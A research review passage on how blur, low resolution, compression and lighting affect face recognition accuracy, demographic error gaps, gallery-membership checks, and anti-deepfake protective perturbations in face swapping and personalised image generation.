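A picture can be far from the unrecognisable cluster and still resemble the wrong person. Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, therefore define recognisability by comparing an embedding $z$ with the average embedding of each person. If $\mu_y$ is the average for the right person,

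$$\text{CCS}=\cos(z,\mu_y),\qquad \text{CCAS}=\text{CCS}-\max_{j\ne y}\cos(z,\mu_j)$$

CCS measures similarity to the right person, and CCAS measures how much that similarity exceeds the similarity to the closest other person. When CCAS is above zero, choosing the nearest average gives the right identity.

In use, the person's identity is unknown, so Tu and colleagues train a copy of the encoder to predict CCS and CCAS from the picture alone. The original encoder still produces the embeddings. They discard frames with a predicted CCAS of zero or less and weight the others by predicted CCS. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs accepted on BRIAR at an FMR of one in a million.

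| Method | ArcFace, trained on web photographs | CosFace, trained on BRIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.5 | 75.0 |
| Weighting only | 26.9 | 84.6 |
| Filtering only | 57.0 | 88.5 |
| Both | 59.8 | 88.9 |

The rise from 0.085 to 0.598 reported in the abstract applies only to the ArcFace encoder, which had not been trained for long-range surveillance. The encoder trained on BRIAR performed better with a plain average than ArcFace did with filtering and weighting.

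Filtering contributes most because CCS weighting only mildly reduces the influence of poor frames. A frame with a CCS of 0.2 still gets a third of the weight of one with 0.6. If a video has 10 frames at 0.6 and 90 at 0.2, the poorer frames hold three quarters of the total weight. Averaging doesn't cancel their errors if those errors all point towards the unrecognisable cluster.

The gain is real, but its size is less certain than it looks from the figures. The rates are consistent with 260 genuine comparisons for the plain average and 249 for the filtered ArcFace results, so 11 comparisons were probably dropped because no frame passed the filter. Counting these as missed matches would lower the 59.8% rate to about 57%. With so few comparisons and only 615 people, the test set may also have too few impostor pairs to reliably set the threshold for an FMR of one in a million.

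The predictor also needs suitable training data. When Tu and colleagues trained it on web photographs instead of BRIAR, ArcFace accepted about 8.6% of genuine pairs on BRIAR, about the same as with a plain average. On IJB-C, where web photographs are suitable training data, the full method raised this share from 78.8% to 87.2%, and an older quality score, CR-FIQA, did equally well.

Tu and colleagues also used the two measures to study Gaussian blur on IJB-C with an ArcFace encoder:

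| Blur | True CCS | True CCAS | Predicted CCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.634 | 0.335 | 0.468 |
| Light | 0.634 | 0.334 | 0.468 |
| Moderate | 0.604 | 0.289 | 0.428 |
| Heavy | 0.487 | 0.083 | 0.255 |

Light blur made almost no difference. Heavy blur lowered similarity to the right person by 23%, but it cut the gap between that similarity and the similarity to the closest other person by 75%. A blurred picture can therefore remain fairly similar to the right person and still be easy to confuse with someone else's. The predictor's estimates were too optimistic at every blur level, so a filter with a threshold of zero would keep some heavily blurred pictures that the encoder misidentifies.

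### The cost of rejection

Suppose 1,000 travellers reach a border gate. The system wrongly rejects 1% of the 900 whose pictures are sharp and 40% of the 100 whose pictures are blurred. It wrongly rejects 49 people in total and lets 951 through. If the operator discards the blurred pictures, the FNMR falls from 4.9% to 1.0%, but only 891 people get through. Sixty people whom the system would have recognised would then need another picture or a manual check.

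If a share $r$ of genuine attempts is rejected for poor quality, the share that succeeds is

$$(1-r)(1-\text{FNMR}_{\text{accepted}})$$

Reporting the false non-match rate (FNMR) only for accepted pictures hides how many were rejected. Some commercial services, for example, achieved high accuracy by refusing most noisy pairs. The harm from a rejection, like the harm from an undetected face, depends on whether anyone can take another picture.

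The choice of quality score determines how many pictures an operator must discard to reach a given accuracy. Shi and Jain removed increasing shares of pictures from LFW and IJB-A and measured accuracy on the rest. Discarding the pictures with the highest predicted uncertainty worked better than discarding those with the lowest face-detector scores, since detectors often find faces that the encoder can't identify.

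Tu and colleagues measured how filtering out poor frames affects matching in security video. The system relied mainly on people's bodies, since the median face was only 33 pixels tall in one collection and 16 in the other, and only the body images were filtered. Some video tracks lost every usable frame, and the share of correct matches that the system could score fell from 77.2% to 70.6% in the first collection and from 80.1% to 72.1% in the second. Mean average precision fell by 1.4 points in the first collection and 0.3 points in the second, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. They recommend weighting alone for identification, and filtering when enough good frames remain or when the system is allowed to return no answer.

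### Is the person in the gallery at all?

An investigative search returns candidates even when the person was never enrolled. A blurred probe makes these false candidates harder to notice, because genuine matches also score low.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* checks a match using the top candidate's other enrolled photographs. If the candidate is the right person, those photographs should also rank near the top. If a stranger came first because of a similar expression, beard or lighting, the stranger's other photographs should rank much lower. The researchers trained a small network to tell the two cases apart using the ranks of three additional photographs. The table gives its accuracy in per cent for African-American men, the largest group in the test. Guessing would score 50%.

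| Encoder | Original mugshot | Blur, $\sigma=5$ pixels | Shrunk to 28 pixels | Simulated turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 93.5 | 70.0 | 54.1 | 80.1 |
| ArcFace | 95.5 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 86.7 |
| AdaFace | 97.7 | 97.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 |

With AdaFace, the ranks were still informative when the probe was badly degraded. But the researchers trained a separate network for each kind of damage, so an operator would need to know which kind the probe had. The method also needs several enrolled photographs of each candidate.

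The comparison with a simple score threshold is less convincing, because the threshold was probably set badly for this task. It scored only about 71% even on original mugshots, while a threshold tuned on similar mugshots scored 99.8% in the 2026 follow-up, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*.

The follow-up replaces the trained network with agreement among ten AdaFace encoders that differ only in their random starting weights. If all ten rank the same person first, the system reports that the person in the probe image is in the gallery. The researchers compared this rule with a fixed threshold tuned on clean probes and with an ideal threshold tuned separately for each kind of probe. In the table, the first number is the percentage of people in the gallery who were reported as present, and the second is the percentage of people outside it who were reported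 as absent. The gallery held two photographs of each of 12,926 people.

| Probe | All ten agree | Fixed threshold | Ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 / 93.9 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.8 / 99.8 |
| Blur, $\sigma=4$ | 86.3 / 97.3 | 33.0 / 100 | 91.1 / 91.0 |
| Shrunk to 18 pixels | 84.2 / 96.7 | 33.0 / 100 | 89.5 / 89.2 |
| Shrunk to 14 pixels | 33.0 / 98.4 | 0.9 / 100 | 64.4 / 65.1 |

The fixed threshold missed two thirds of enrolled people at moderate damage and almost all of them at 14 pixels. Agreement was about as accurate overall as the ideal threshold on degraded probes, but it missed more enrolled people and raised fewer false alarms.

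When all ten encoders returned the same match for an enrolled person's probe, the match was correct in at least 97% of cases, even at 14 pixels. That figure excludes searches for people who aren't in the gallery. If only 100 of 1,000 probes at that resolution showed enrolled people, the encoders would agree on about 33 of those 100, nearly always correctly, and on about 14 of the other 900, always wrongly. Only about two thirds of the reported matches would then be correct.

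Agreement among the ten encoders could be less reliable with real galleries. A larger gallery contains more lookalikes, and because the encoders share the same structure and training photographs, they may make the same mistakes. The test gallery also contained only good mugshots. If it had included blurred pictures, all ten encoders might have matched a blurred probe to the same blurred picture of a stranger.

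The ideal threshold depended mostly on image quality and much less on the gallery. It fell from 0.495 for original probes to about 0.37 at moderate damage and 0.32 at 14 pixels. The researchers call this threshold impossible in practice because nobody knows a probe's condition in advance. A system might be able to get close to it by estimating quality from the probe itself and choosing the threshold accordingly, though neither study tested this.

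## Do corruptions harm some demographic groups more than others?

Corruption usually widens accuracy gaps between demographic groups, but the most affected group depends on the type of corruption. Blur and low resolution cause more errors for women than for men. Heavy JPEG compression lowers accuracy most for people with darker skin, while overexposure lowers it most for people with lighter skin. The gaps widen partly because encoders are closer to failing for some groups even on clean images.

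To isolate the inequality that a corruption adds, subtract the gap on clean images. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the error rates of two groups, the extra gap is

$$\left(E_A^{\text{corrupt}}-E_B^{\text{corrupt}}\right)-\left(E_A^{\text{clean}}-E_B^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

A positive value can occur because the corruption lowers match scores more in group A, or because it lowers them equally in both groups but group A had less margin to begin with.

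### Searching with a blurred or small probe

*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) searched sharp galleries with degraded probes. The researchers used about 127,000 pictures of 26,400 African-American and Caucasian men and women from MORPH, a collection of controlled photographs. Each person's newest picture was the probe, and the older ones went into the gallery. They blurred the probes with a Gaussian filter ($\sigma$ from 1 to 5 pixels) or shrank them from 224 pixels to between 84 and 28. They tested three 100-layer encoders, trained with the ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace losses.

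With all three encoders, the probe's score against the right person fell as the image got worse, while its best score against a stranger hardly changed. With ArcFace, the search ranked a stranger first for more than 1% of probes in both female groups at $\sigma=5$, and for more than 10% at 28 by 28 pixels. The gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-Americans and Caucasians.

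A search can return the wrong person even if no stranger becomes more similar to the probe. Suppose a sharp probe scores 0.70 against the right person and 0.40 against the closest stranger. If blur lowers the right person's score to 0.35, the stranger, whose score is still 0.40, comes first. The highest stranger score is probably stable because, although blur may change which stranger it belongs to, someone in a gallery of thousands will nearly always score about as high.

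Women had a smaller margin between right-person and best-stranger scores, even with clean images. The table shows two measures of this margin for ArcFace, with 2,797 people in each group and one gallery picture per person. The separation $d'$ is the difference between the average right-person score and the average best-stranger score, divided by their typical spread. The tail gap is the distance between the lowest 0.1% of right-person scores and the highest 0.1% of best-stranger scores. A negative gap means the tails overlap.

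| Group | Separation $d'$ | Tail gap |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 9.55 | 0.060 |
| Caucasian men | 8.43 | 0.059 |
| Caucasian women | 6.84 | 0.018 |
| African-American women | 6.82 | −0.044 |

Blur can raise the error rate much more in a group with a smaller margin, even if it does equal damage to both groups' images. Suppose the right person's score exceeds the closest stranger's by an average of 0.50 in one group and 0.40 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both. On clean images, the search fails on about 0.002% and 0.04% of probes. If blur lowers every lead by 0.15, the error rates rise to 0.2% and 1.9%. Measuring how far the right person's score falls in each group would show whether blur also does more damage to women's images.

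The number of other people in the gallery doesn't explain the women's higher error rates, because the full MORPH set contains more men than women. But every probe in the test showed someone in the gallery, whereas error rates in practice also depend on how often each group's probes show people who aren't in it.

### Searches with a threshold

Cuellar and colleagues found a different pattern when they searched a gallery of 167 synthetic faces with a fixed threshold. False matches were more common for Black people, especially Black women, but the differences between groups shrank as image quality fell. Differences in missed matches grew, and Asian and Black women were generally missed most often. Both results are compatible with those of Bhatta and colleagues, whose search had no threshold and so always returned a candidate.

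The synthetic faces make the size of these differences uncertain. Software assigned the race labels, and the researchers assumed it made no errors. Only about 5% of the generated faces were labeled Black.

Luevano and colleagues also found fewer false matches at low resolution, in photographs of real people. Their test set, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), has 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs for each of four groups that it calls African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. With their encoder trained on full-resolution images, the FMR for African faces fell from 0.74% (about 22 false matches) at full resolution to 0.33% (about 10) with 28-pixel probes. For Caucasian faces it fell from 0.07% (about 2) to zero. The gap between the two groups halved in percentage points, but this result is based on very few false matches.

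Training on low-resolution images did not reliably make the encoder fairer. At full resolution, the version trained on 28-pixel images had an FMR of 1.37% for African faces, almost twice that of the ordinary version, although the researchers had set both thresholds the same way on another dataset.

### Blur, noise and overexposure

Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction*, tested four encoders on a wider range of corruptions, degrading one photograph in each MORPH pair. The measure they call accuracy is evidently the percentage of genuine pairs accepted at an FMR of one in 100. It falls as low as 1%, which would be almost impossible for ordinary accuracy on equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs.

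Blur, occlusion and noise all widened the gap between ArcFace's acceptance rates for men and women. On clean images, it accepted 99.9% of men's pairs and 99.7% of women's. Under Gaussian blur with $\sigma=4$, it accepted 81.1% and 63.5%. Covering the part of the face that a protective mask would hide widened the gap more than blur did, with rates of 92.0% for men and 69.0% for women. Salt-and-pepper noise on 3% of pixels reduced the rates to 71.7% and 55.9%.

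Majumdar and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise, by contrast, affects men and women equally. But their strongest noise was often less harmful than their strongest blur, so it is fairer to compare noise and blur at settings that reduce men's acceptance rate to a similar level. In the table, the gap is the men's acceptance rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Encoder | Clean gap | Blur: men / women | Gap | Gaussian noise: men / women | Gap |
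|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.2 | 93.7 / 85.8 | 7.9 | 94.1 / 90.7 | 3.4 |
| SENet50 | 5.9 | 91.2 / 79.4 | 11.8 | 89.9 / 84.5 | 5.5 |
| ResNet50 | 5.0 | 94.3 / 89.8 | 4.5 | 93.6 / 82.8 | 10.8 |
| LightCNN-29 | 0.2 | 99.7 / 98.4 | 1.3 | 99.6 / 98.5 | 1.1 |

Noise affected the sexes more equally than blur did for two encoders, less equally for ResNet50 and about as equally for LightCNN-29. The conclusion that noise affects both sexes equally is based partly on ResNet50's gap between the sexes at the strongest noise level, which was only slightly larger than its gap on clean images. At the next lower noise level, the gap was twice as large as on clean images.

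A small gap between groups can also mean that an encoder fails for nearly everyone. With 28-pixel probes, ArcFace accepted 9.6% of men's pairs and 13.9% of women's, so women were no longer at a disadvantage, but most pairs in both groups were rejected.

Overexposure is the clearest example of a corruption that creates inequality. ArcFace accepted more than 99.9% of clean pairs for both light-skinned and dark-skinned people. When Majumdar and colleagues doubled the brightness of one picture in each pair, it accepted 43.8% for light-skinned people and 85.5% for dark-skinned people. The likely cause is that doubling clips bright pixels to white, which erases more detail in lighter skin. On a scale from 0 to 1, pixel values of 0.6 and 0.7 both become 1, while 0.30 and 0.35 become 0.6 and 0.7 and remain distinct. Blur and salt-and-pepper noise also lowered acceptance more for light-skinned people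 in this dataset.

Lighting may account for part of the performance gap between demographic groups that researchers measure on supposedly clean images. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) found that controlling the brightness of facial skin reduced the gap between Caucasian and African-American women by about 30% to 58%. One method was to compare only photographs with almost the same skin brightness.

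### Do encoders use different frequencies for different groups?

Huber and colleagues tested seven encoders on RFW photographs. In most of them, low frequencies influenced match scores more for African faces than for other groups, and high frequencies influenced them more for Asian faces. In AdaFace, however, high frequencies had more influence for African faces than for the other groups.

The training data can change this balance. When the researchers left out African faces, accuracy on African pairs fell from 92.9% to 80.3%, and the lowest frequencies became even more important for those pairs.

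The frequency results from Huber and colleagues suggest that blur, which removes high frequencies, might harm recognition of Asian faces more and African faces less, but they didn't test blur or noise. Their measure also gives only each band's share of the total influence, so a larger share for high frequencies doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in the score. Other results are mixed. Blur harmed recognition of light-skinned people more than dark-skinned people in the MORPH test, as the frequency results would suggest. JPEG compression also removes fine detail, but it harms recognition of dark-skinned people the most.

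### Compression

In *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022) tested an ArcFace encoder on RFW pairs after compressing both photographs in each pair with JPEG. They grouped the pairs by features such as skin type, from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Skin type | Original | Quality 15 | Quality 5 | Points lost at quality 5 |
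|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 86.9 | 72.4 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 68.5 | 27.9 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 86.1 | 67.1 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 67.3 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 94.9 | 86.0 | 60.3 | 34.5 |
| 6 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 61.8 | 33.1 |

On the original images, the encoder was more accurate for the two darkest skin types than for types 1, 3 and 4, but at quality 5 it was least accurate for them, so an existing disadvantage can't explain the result. The 34.55% that the abstract reports as the harm to darker skin is the total loss of accuracy for type 5. Type 2 lost 27.88 points, so type 5 lost about 7 points more.

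Rounding may explain why JPEG does more harm to images of dark skin. The rounding steps are fixed in grey levels, but shading on dark skin usually covers fewer grey levels. A feature that varies by 10% of the skin's pixel value varies by 18 levels where that value is 180, but by only 9 where it is 90. Coarse rounding therefore removes the feature from the darker skin first.

Yucer and colleagues suspect that the loss of colour detail also contributes. When they kept colour at full resolution, the spread in false match rate between groups of facial features fell by about 16% in one test and 11% in another. Training on compressed images raised average accuracy at quality 5 from 66.5% to 80.4%, but left the gap between skin types 2 and 5 at about 9 points.

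Hurtik and Sochor also measured the gap between the highest and lowest EER among five skin-tone groups, using the everyday photographs in their codec benchmark. At 1,024 bytes, JPEG 2000 widened this gap by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points with the three encoders unconnected to the company's own codec. Hurtik and Sochor say the other codecs widened it by at most 1.7 points, though the largest increases in their table are 1.3 points with these three encoders and 1.6 with EdgeFace.

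| Encoder | Skin-tone gap, clean → JPEG 2000 | Overall EER, clean → JPEG 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.37 → 5.08 | 0.22 → 8.67 |
| LVFace-L | 0.33 → 3.74 | 0.31 → 11.58 |
| TopoFR-R100 | 0.26 → 5.22 | 0.19 → 9.08 |

The gap grew by a factor of 11 to 20, but the overall EER grew by a factor of 37 to 48. JPEG 2000 therefore seems to have widened the gap mainly by raising everyone's error rate. The darkest group was among the easiest to recognise, so the gap doesn't measure a consistent disadvantage for darker skin. A model estimated the skin tones, and the two darkest groups contained only seven and five people, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

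Color FERET has recorded ethnicity labels and larger groups. For ArcFace, compressing images to 1,024 bytes with JPEG 2000 widened the gap between the four main ethnic groups from 0.18 to 3.62 points. No other codec raised it above 0.76 at that size. At 512 bytes, the gap reached 12.3 points with JPEG and 8.4 with HEIF, two of the codecs that fail at that size, but stayed at 0.6 with WebP.

False match rates (FMRs) differed between demographic groups even before compression. At a threshold that gave an overall FMR of 1%, ArcFace's FMR was about 3% to 4% for Black people and below 1% for white people, whichever codec Hurtik and Sochor used. Yucer and colleagues compressed both photographs in a pair instead of one, and did find a larger increase in false matches for people with darker skin. The unrecognisable cluster may explain the difference.

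In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine neural compression models and found that strong compression lightened the skin of African faces, while it changed other groups less. A classifier trained to recognise skin type detected the effect, which common measures of pixel fidelity missed. Human annotators confirmed that skin types had changed, although the classifier also made uneven errors on blurred images. Balanced training data reduced the bias only in some cases.

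Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether a face matcher still recognised the people. In the Innovatrics benchmark, the larger version of the company's codec brightened dark-skinned faces by 1.3% and light-skinned faces by 0.2%, but the gap between the two groups' error rates didn't widen unusually.

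## How do corruptions affect identity encoders used in image generation?

In the few published measurements, mild noise, blur or compression in a reference photograph makes a generated face only slightly less similar to the person. The same corruptions can remove much of the protection that people add to photographs to stop generators from copying their faces. Some tests may overstate how much protection survives, because they count the corruption's own damage to the face as protection.

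### The encoder as the source of identity

A face swapper puts one person's face (the source) into a picture of somebody else (the target), keeping the target's pose, expression and background. *Smooth-Swap* (2021) describes the usual design. An identity encoder computes an embedding of the source face, and a generator combines this embedding with the target picture to draw the new face. During training, a third network pushes the generator towards realistic pictures, while the encoder's weights stay fixed. *ID-Eraser* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists eight face swappers with a separate module for extracting identity.

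Personalised image generators draw a person in new scenes. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides them into two types. Training-free systems such as InstantID pass a reference photograph through an existing face encoder or general image encoder. Training-based systems such as DreamBooth adjust the generator's weights on a few photographs, so they don't need a face encoder to supply the identity.

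If the generator's only information about a person is an embedding, it can't correct an error in that embedding. When blur has shifted the reference photograph's embedding, even a generated face that matches that embedding exactly will be less similar to sharp photographs of the person.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, provide the most direct measurement. They corrupted source photographs, swapped 1,000 pairs of faces with a system called SimSwap, and used ArcFace to compare each result with its source. The average similarity was 0.534 without corruption. Blur lowered it to 0.529 (about 1%), noise to 0.495 and compression to 0.498 (about 7% each). The study looked for corruptions that do little harm to unprotected pictures, so these results don't show the effect of heavy blur or noise.

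Yam, Guo and Lau (2025) tested a diffusion-based face swapper in *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours*. The similarity between the source and the swapped face was 0.119 without corruption, 0.123 after blur and 0.119 after JPEG compression. These figures are weak evidence of robustness because 0.119 is close to the score for two strangers, so there was little similarity for corruption to reduce. The compression was probably also very light, since swaps made from compressed and uncompressed sources apparently differed by a root-mean-square error of only 0.002 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

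In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) used image generators to restore photographs with mild, moderate and severe blur, low resolution or darkness. The generators lost more of the person's identity when the damage was severe. Several of them take the picture itself as input, so the result doesn't isolate the effect on a face encoder. The researchers work for Phota Labs, whose own product was among the systems compared and reduced the loss.

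### The encoder as a resemblance score

Developers also use face encoders to measure whether a generated picture resembles the right person. Ren and colleagues average the embeddings $f(r_i)$ of several photographs of the person, scale the average to length one, and compare it with the embedding of the generated picture $y$:

$$a=\frac{\sum_i f(r_i)}{\left\|\sum_i f(r_i)\right\|},\qquad s=\cos(f(y),a)$$

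Averaging makes the score less dependent on the pose or lighting of any one photograph. It also reduces the effect of noise, but not the effect of blur that all the photographs share.

A single degraded reference can reverse the order of identity scores. In the toy model of the unrecognisable cluster, a heavily blurred reference is closer to an equally blurred stranger than to a sharp picture of the right person. A generator that produces blurry faces could therefore appear to preserve identity better than one that produces sharp faces.

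Sometimes no clean reference exists, so *LAFR* (2025), a paper on face restoration, compares restored versions of real damaged photographs with the damaged originals. The test is meant to catch restorations that drift towards an unrelated person, which get a low score. But a program that returned the damaged photograph unchanged would score a perfect 1, so the measure can't identify the best restoration by itself.

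The choice of reference photograph matters for clean images too. According to *Meta-LoRA* (2025), scores are too high when developers compare a generated face with the same photograph they gave the generator, because embeddings also respond to a matching pose or gaze. It proposes comparing the face with other photographs of the person. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) does this with 24 photographs per person, and still finds that a swapped face can score higher than a real photograph of that person. A high cosine similarity therefore does not prove a good likeness. Ren and colleagues also collected judgements from the subjects and people who know them.

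Scores are also misleading if developers trained the generator to raise similarity scores from the same encoder. *LAFR* calls this metric leakage. In its experiments, training with ArcFace improved the ArcFace-based score but made the pictures look worse. *MYSTIQUE* avoids the problem by training with AdaFace and reporting ArcFace scores in its main results.

### Protective perturbations under noise, blur and JPEG

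A protective perturbation is a small change that someone makes to a photograph before publishing it, so that a generator fails to copy the face. It is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Against a generator that relies on an encoder $f$, a common approach is to look for the change $\delta$ that moves the embedding furthest without altering any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left[1-\cos\left(f(x+\delta),f(x)\right)\right]$$

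The person protecting a photograph usually doesn't know which encoder the generator will use, so *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) computes the protective change to the picture against publicly available face encoders. It also randomly transforms the picture during the computation so that the protection survives operations such as resizing and cropping.

Websites routinely resize and compress uploaded photographs, so protection has to survive both. Yao and colleagues compared several protection methods using SimSwap. The table gives the similarity between the swapped face and the source face, so a lower figure means less of the source face was copied.

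| Source photographs | No corruption | Noise | Blur | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.534 | 0.495 | 0.529 | 0.498 |
| Ordinary protection | 0.192 | 0.355 | 0.521 | 0.366 |
| Protection trained on random corruptions | 0.304 | 0.359 | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Protection trained on selected corruptions | 0.181 | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.236 |

The effect of a protection is the difference between the protected and unprotected figures in the same column. For ordinary protection, the effect is 0.342 without corruption, 0.140 with noise, 0.132 with compression and 0.008 with blur. Mild blur probably weakens the protection most because the perturbation consists largely of fine patterns, which blur removes while leaving the coarse patterns that carry most of the identity.

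Yao and colleagues developed the method in the last row, in which a small network chooses which corruptions to apply while the software computes the protection for each photograph. Its effect is 0.353 without corruption and still 0.295 under blur. Preparing for only one kind of corruption works less well, since perturbations computed with noise alone remained effective under noise but lost almost all their effect under blur.

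*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) studies generators that learn a face by fine-tuning on photographs. The perturbation has to disrupt the fine-tuning, and a face encoder is used only to score the results. Pictures without a detectable face count as zero in the score. The table compares three protections, including PDM, the paper's own method.

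| Training photographs | No corruption | JPEG | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.408 | 0.416 |
| MetaCloak | 0.321 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.165 |

PhotoGuard works fairly well on uncorrupted photographs but loses its effect under both JPEG compression and blur. MetaCloak keeps nearly all of its effect, which was already small. PDM keeps 88% of its effect under JPEG and 70% under blur, partly because its training included JPEG compression, resizing and noise. The test covered only ten people, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. No method, including PDM, kept its protection under every kind of processing Park and colleagues tried.

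### The control that such tests need

A corruption can weaken a protective perturbation, which makes the face easier to copy, and it can damage the face itself, which makes it harder to copy. To separate the two effects, researchers have to apply the same corruption to unprotected photographs. Let $S$ be the similarity score, $x$ the original photograph, $p$ its protected version and $C$ the corruption. Then

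$$S(x)-S(C(p))=\big[S(x)-S(C(x))\big]+\big[S(C(x))-S(C(p))\big]$$

A test without the control measures only the left-hand side. The first bracket on the right is the damage caused by the corruption itself, and the second is the protection that remains.

In Yao and colleagues' results for ordinary protection under noise, the apparent effect is $0.534-0.355=0.179$, or 52% of the effect without corruption. But the noise itself causes 0.039 of this, so the protection retains only 0.140, or 41% of its effect without corruption. Counting the damage from corruption as protection causes a larger error as the corruption gets stronger. If the blur is so heavy that the encoder can't recognise anyone, a useless protection will appear to work perfectly.

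Yao et al., Yam et al. and Park et al. all include the control. In Yam et al.'s test, protected photographs scored 0.034 after blur and 0.033 after JPEG compression, while unprotected ones scored 0.123 and 0.119. The protection therefore survived, although the swapper had transferred little identity in the first place.

Xiong and colleagues compare corrupted protected photographs only with uncorrupted unprotected ones. With the generator IP-Adapter, their protection lowered the average similarity from 0.382 to 0.036. After blur, the protected photographs scored 0.220, so more than half of the reduction disappeared, and some of what remained may have been damage from the blur. With another generator, Infinite-ID, JPEG compression lowered the score of protected photographs from 0.444 to 0.384. Compression is unlikely to have strengthened the protective perturbation, so it probably lowered the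 score by damaging the face. When discussing other protections, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that compression can make the suppression of identity "appear stronger".

They also tested blur with larger filter windows but kept the Gaussian's width at 1.5 pixels. Since a Gaussian has little weight far from its centre, enlarging the window makes the blur only slightly stronger. This test therefore adds little evidence about heavy blur.

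*Beauty and the Beast* (2026) finds that its protection outperforms Yam and colleagues' under blur and JPEG compression. Ranking the two methods under the same corruption doesn't require a control for the corruption's own damage, because that damage is the same for both. However, the ranking alone isn't enough to determine how much protection either method provides.

*Phantom* (2026) reports that similarity rose by no more than 10% when its protected photographs were compressed, blurred or resized. The protection may have survived, or it may have weakened while the corruption damaged the face, which would also limit the rise in similarity. *IDProtector* (2024) reports that its protection remained effective under JPEG compression at quality 85, which is much milder than the settings in the face recognition benchmarks.

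### ID-Eraser as an example

ID-Eraser computes a photograph's ArcFace embedding, changes it with a small network, and regenerates the whole photograph from the original and the changed embedding. It is trained to produce images that look like the original but have a different ArcFace embedding.

Luo and colleagues tested whether four face encoders could still match protected photographs to the right person in a database. The table gives the share of photographs for which the right person ranked first.

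| Photographs | ArcFace | FaceNet | VGGFace | SFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, no corruption | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.880 |
| Protected, no corruption | 0.342 | 0.192 | 0.136 | 0.532 | 0.301 |
| Protected, JPEG | 0.337 | 0.189 | 0.136 | 0.515 | 0.294 |
| Protected, noise | 0.301 | 0.183 | 0.131 | 0.499 | 0.279 |
| Protected, blur | 0.278 | 0.141 | 0.119 | 0.486 | 0.256 |

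Luo and colleagues compare the last three rows with the first and conclude that the protection is robust. But the table has no row for unprotected photographs with the same corruptions. With blur, the gap to uncorrupted, unprotected photographs grew from 0.579 to 0.624, which would mean that blur strengthened the protection. More likely, blur made all faces harder to recognise. If it had reduced matching of unprotected photographs to 0.60, for example, the gap due to protection would be only 0.344.

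The corruptions were mostly mild, so the real loss is probably smaller than in this example. Four of the five noise levels were below the weakest level in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, and even that level barely affected the best encoders. Unprotected photographs would probably have matched far more than 30% of the time under this noise, so much of ID-Eraser's effect is probably real. How much of the effect remains under blur is harder to estimate.

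The corruption test also covers only photograph matching, not face swapping. In a separate test without corruption, ID-Eraser lowered the similarity score between the source and the swapped face from 76 to 36 on Tencent's face-matching service. Luo and colleagues didn't repeat this test after blurring or compressing the protected photographs, so their results don't show whether a face swapper could then copy the face.

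A protected face can still score as similar to the original even when the rate of first-place matches is low. The average ArcFace similarity between a protected photograph and its original was 0.49. This is above the 0.35 threshold from the earlier examples, so a one-to-one comparison would accept a pair with that score as the same person.
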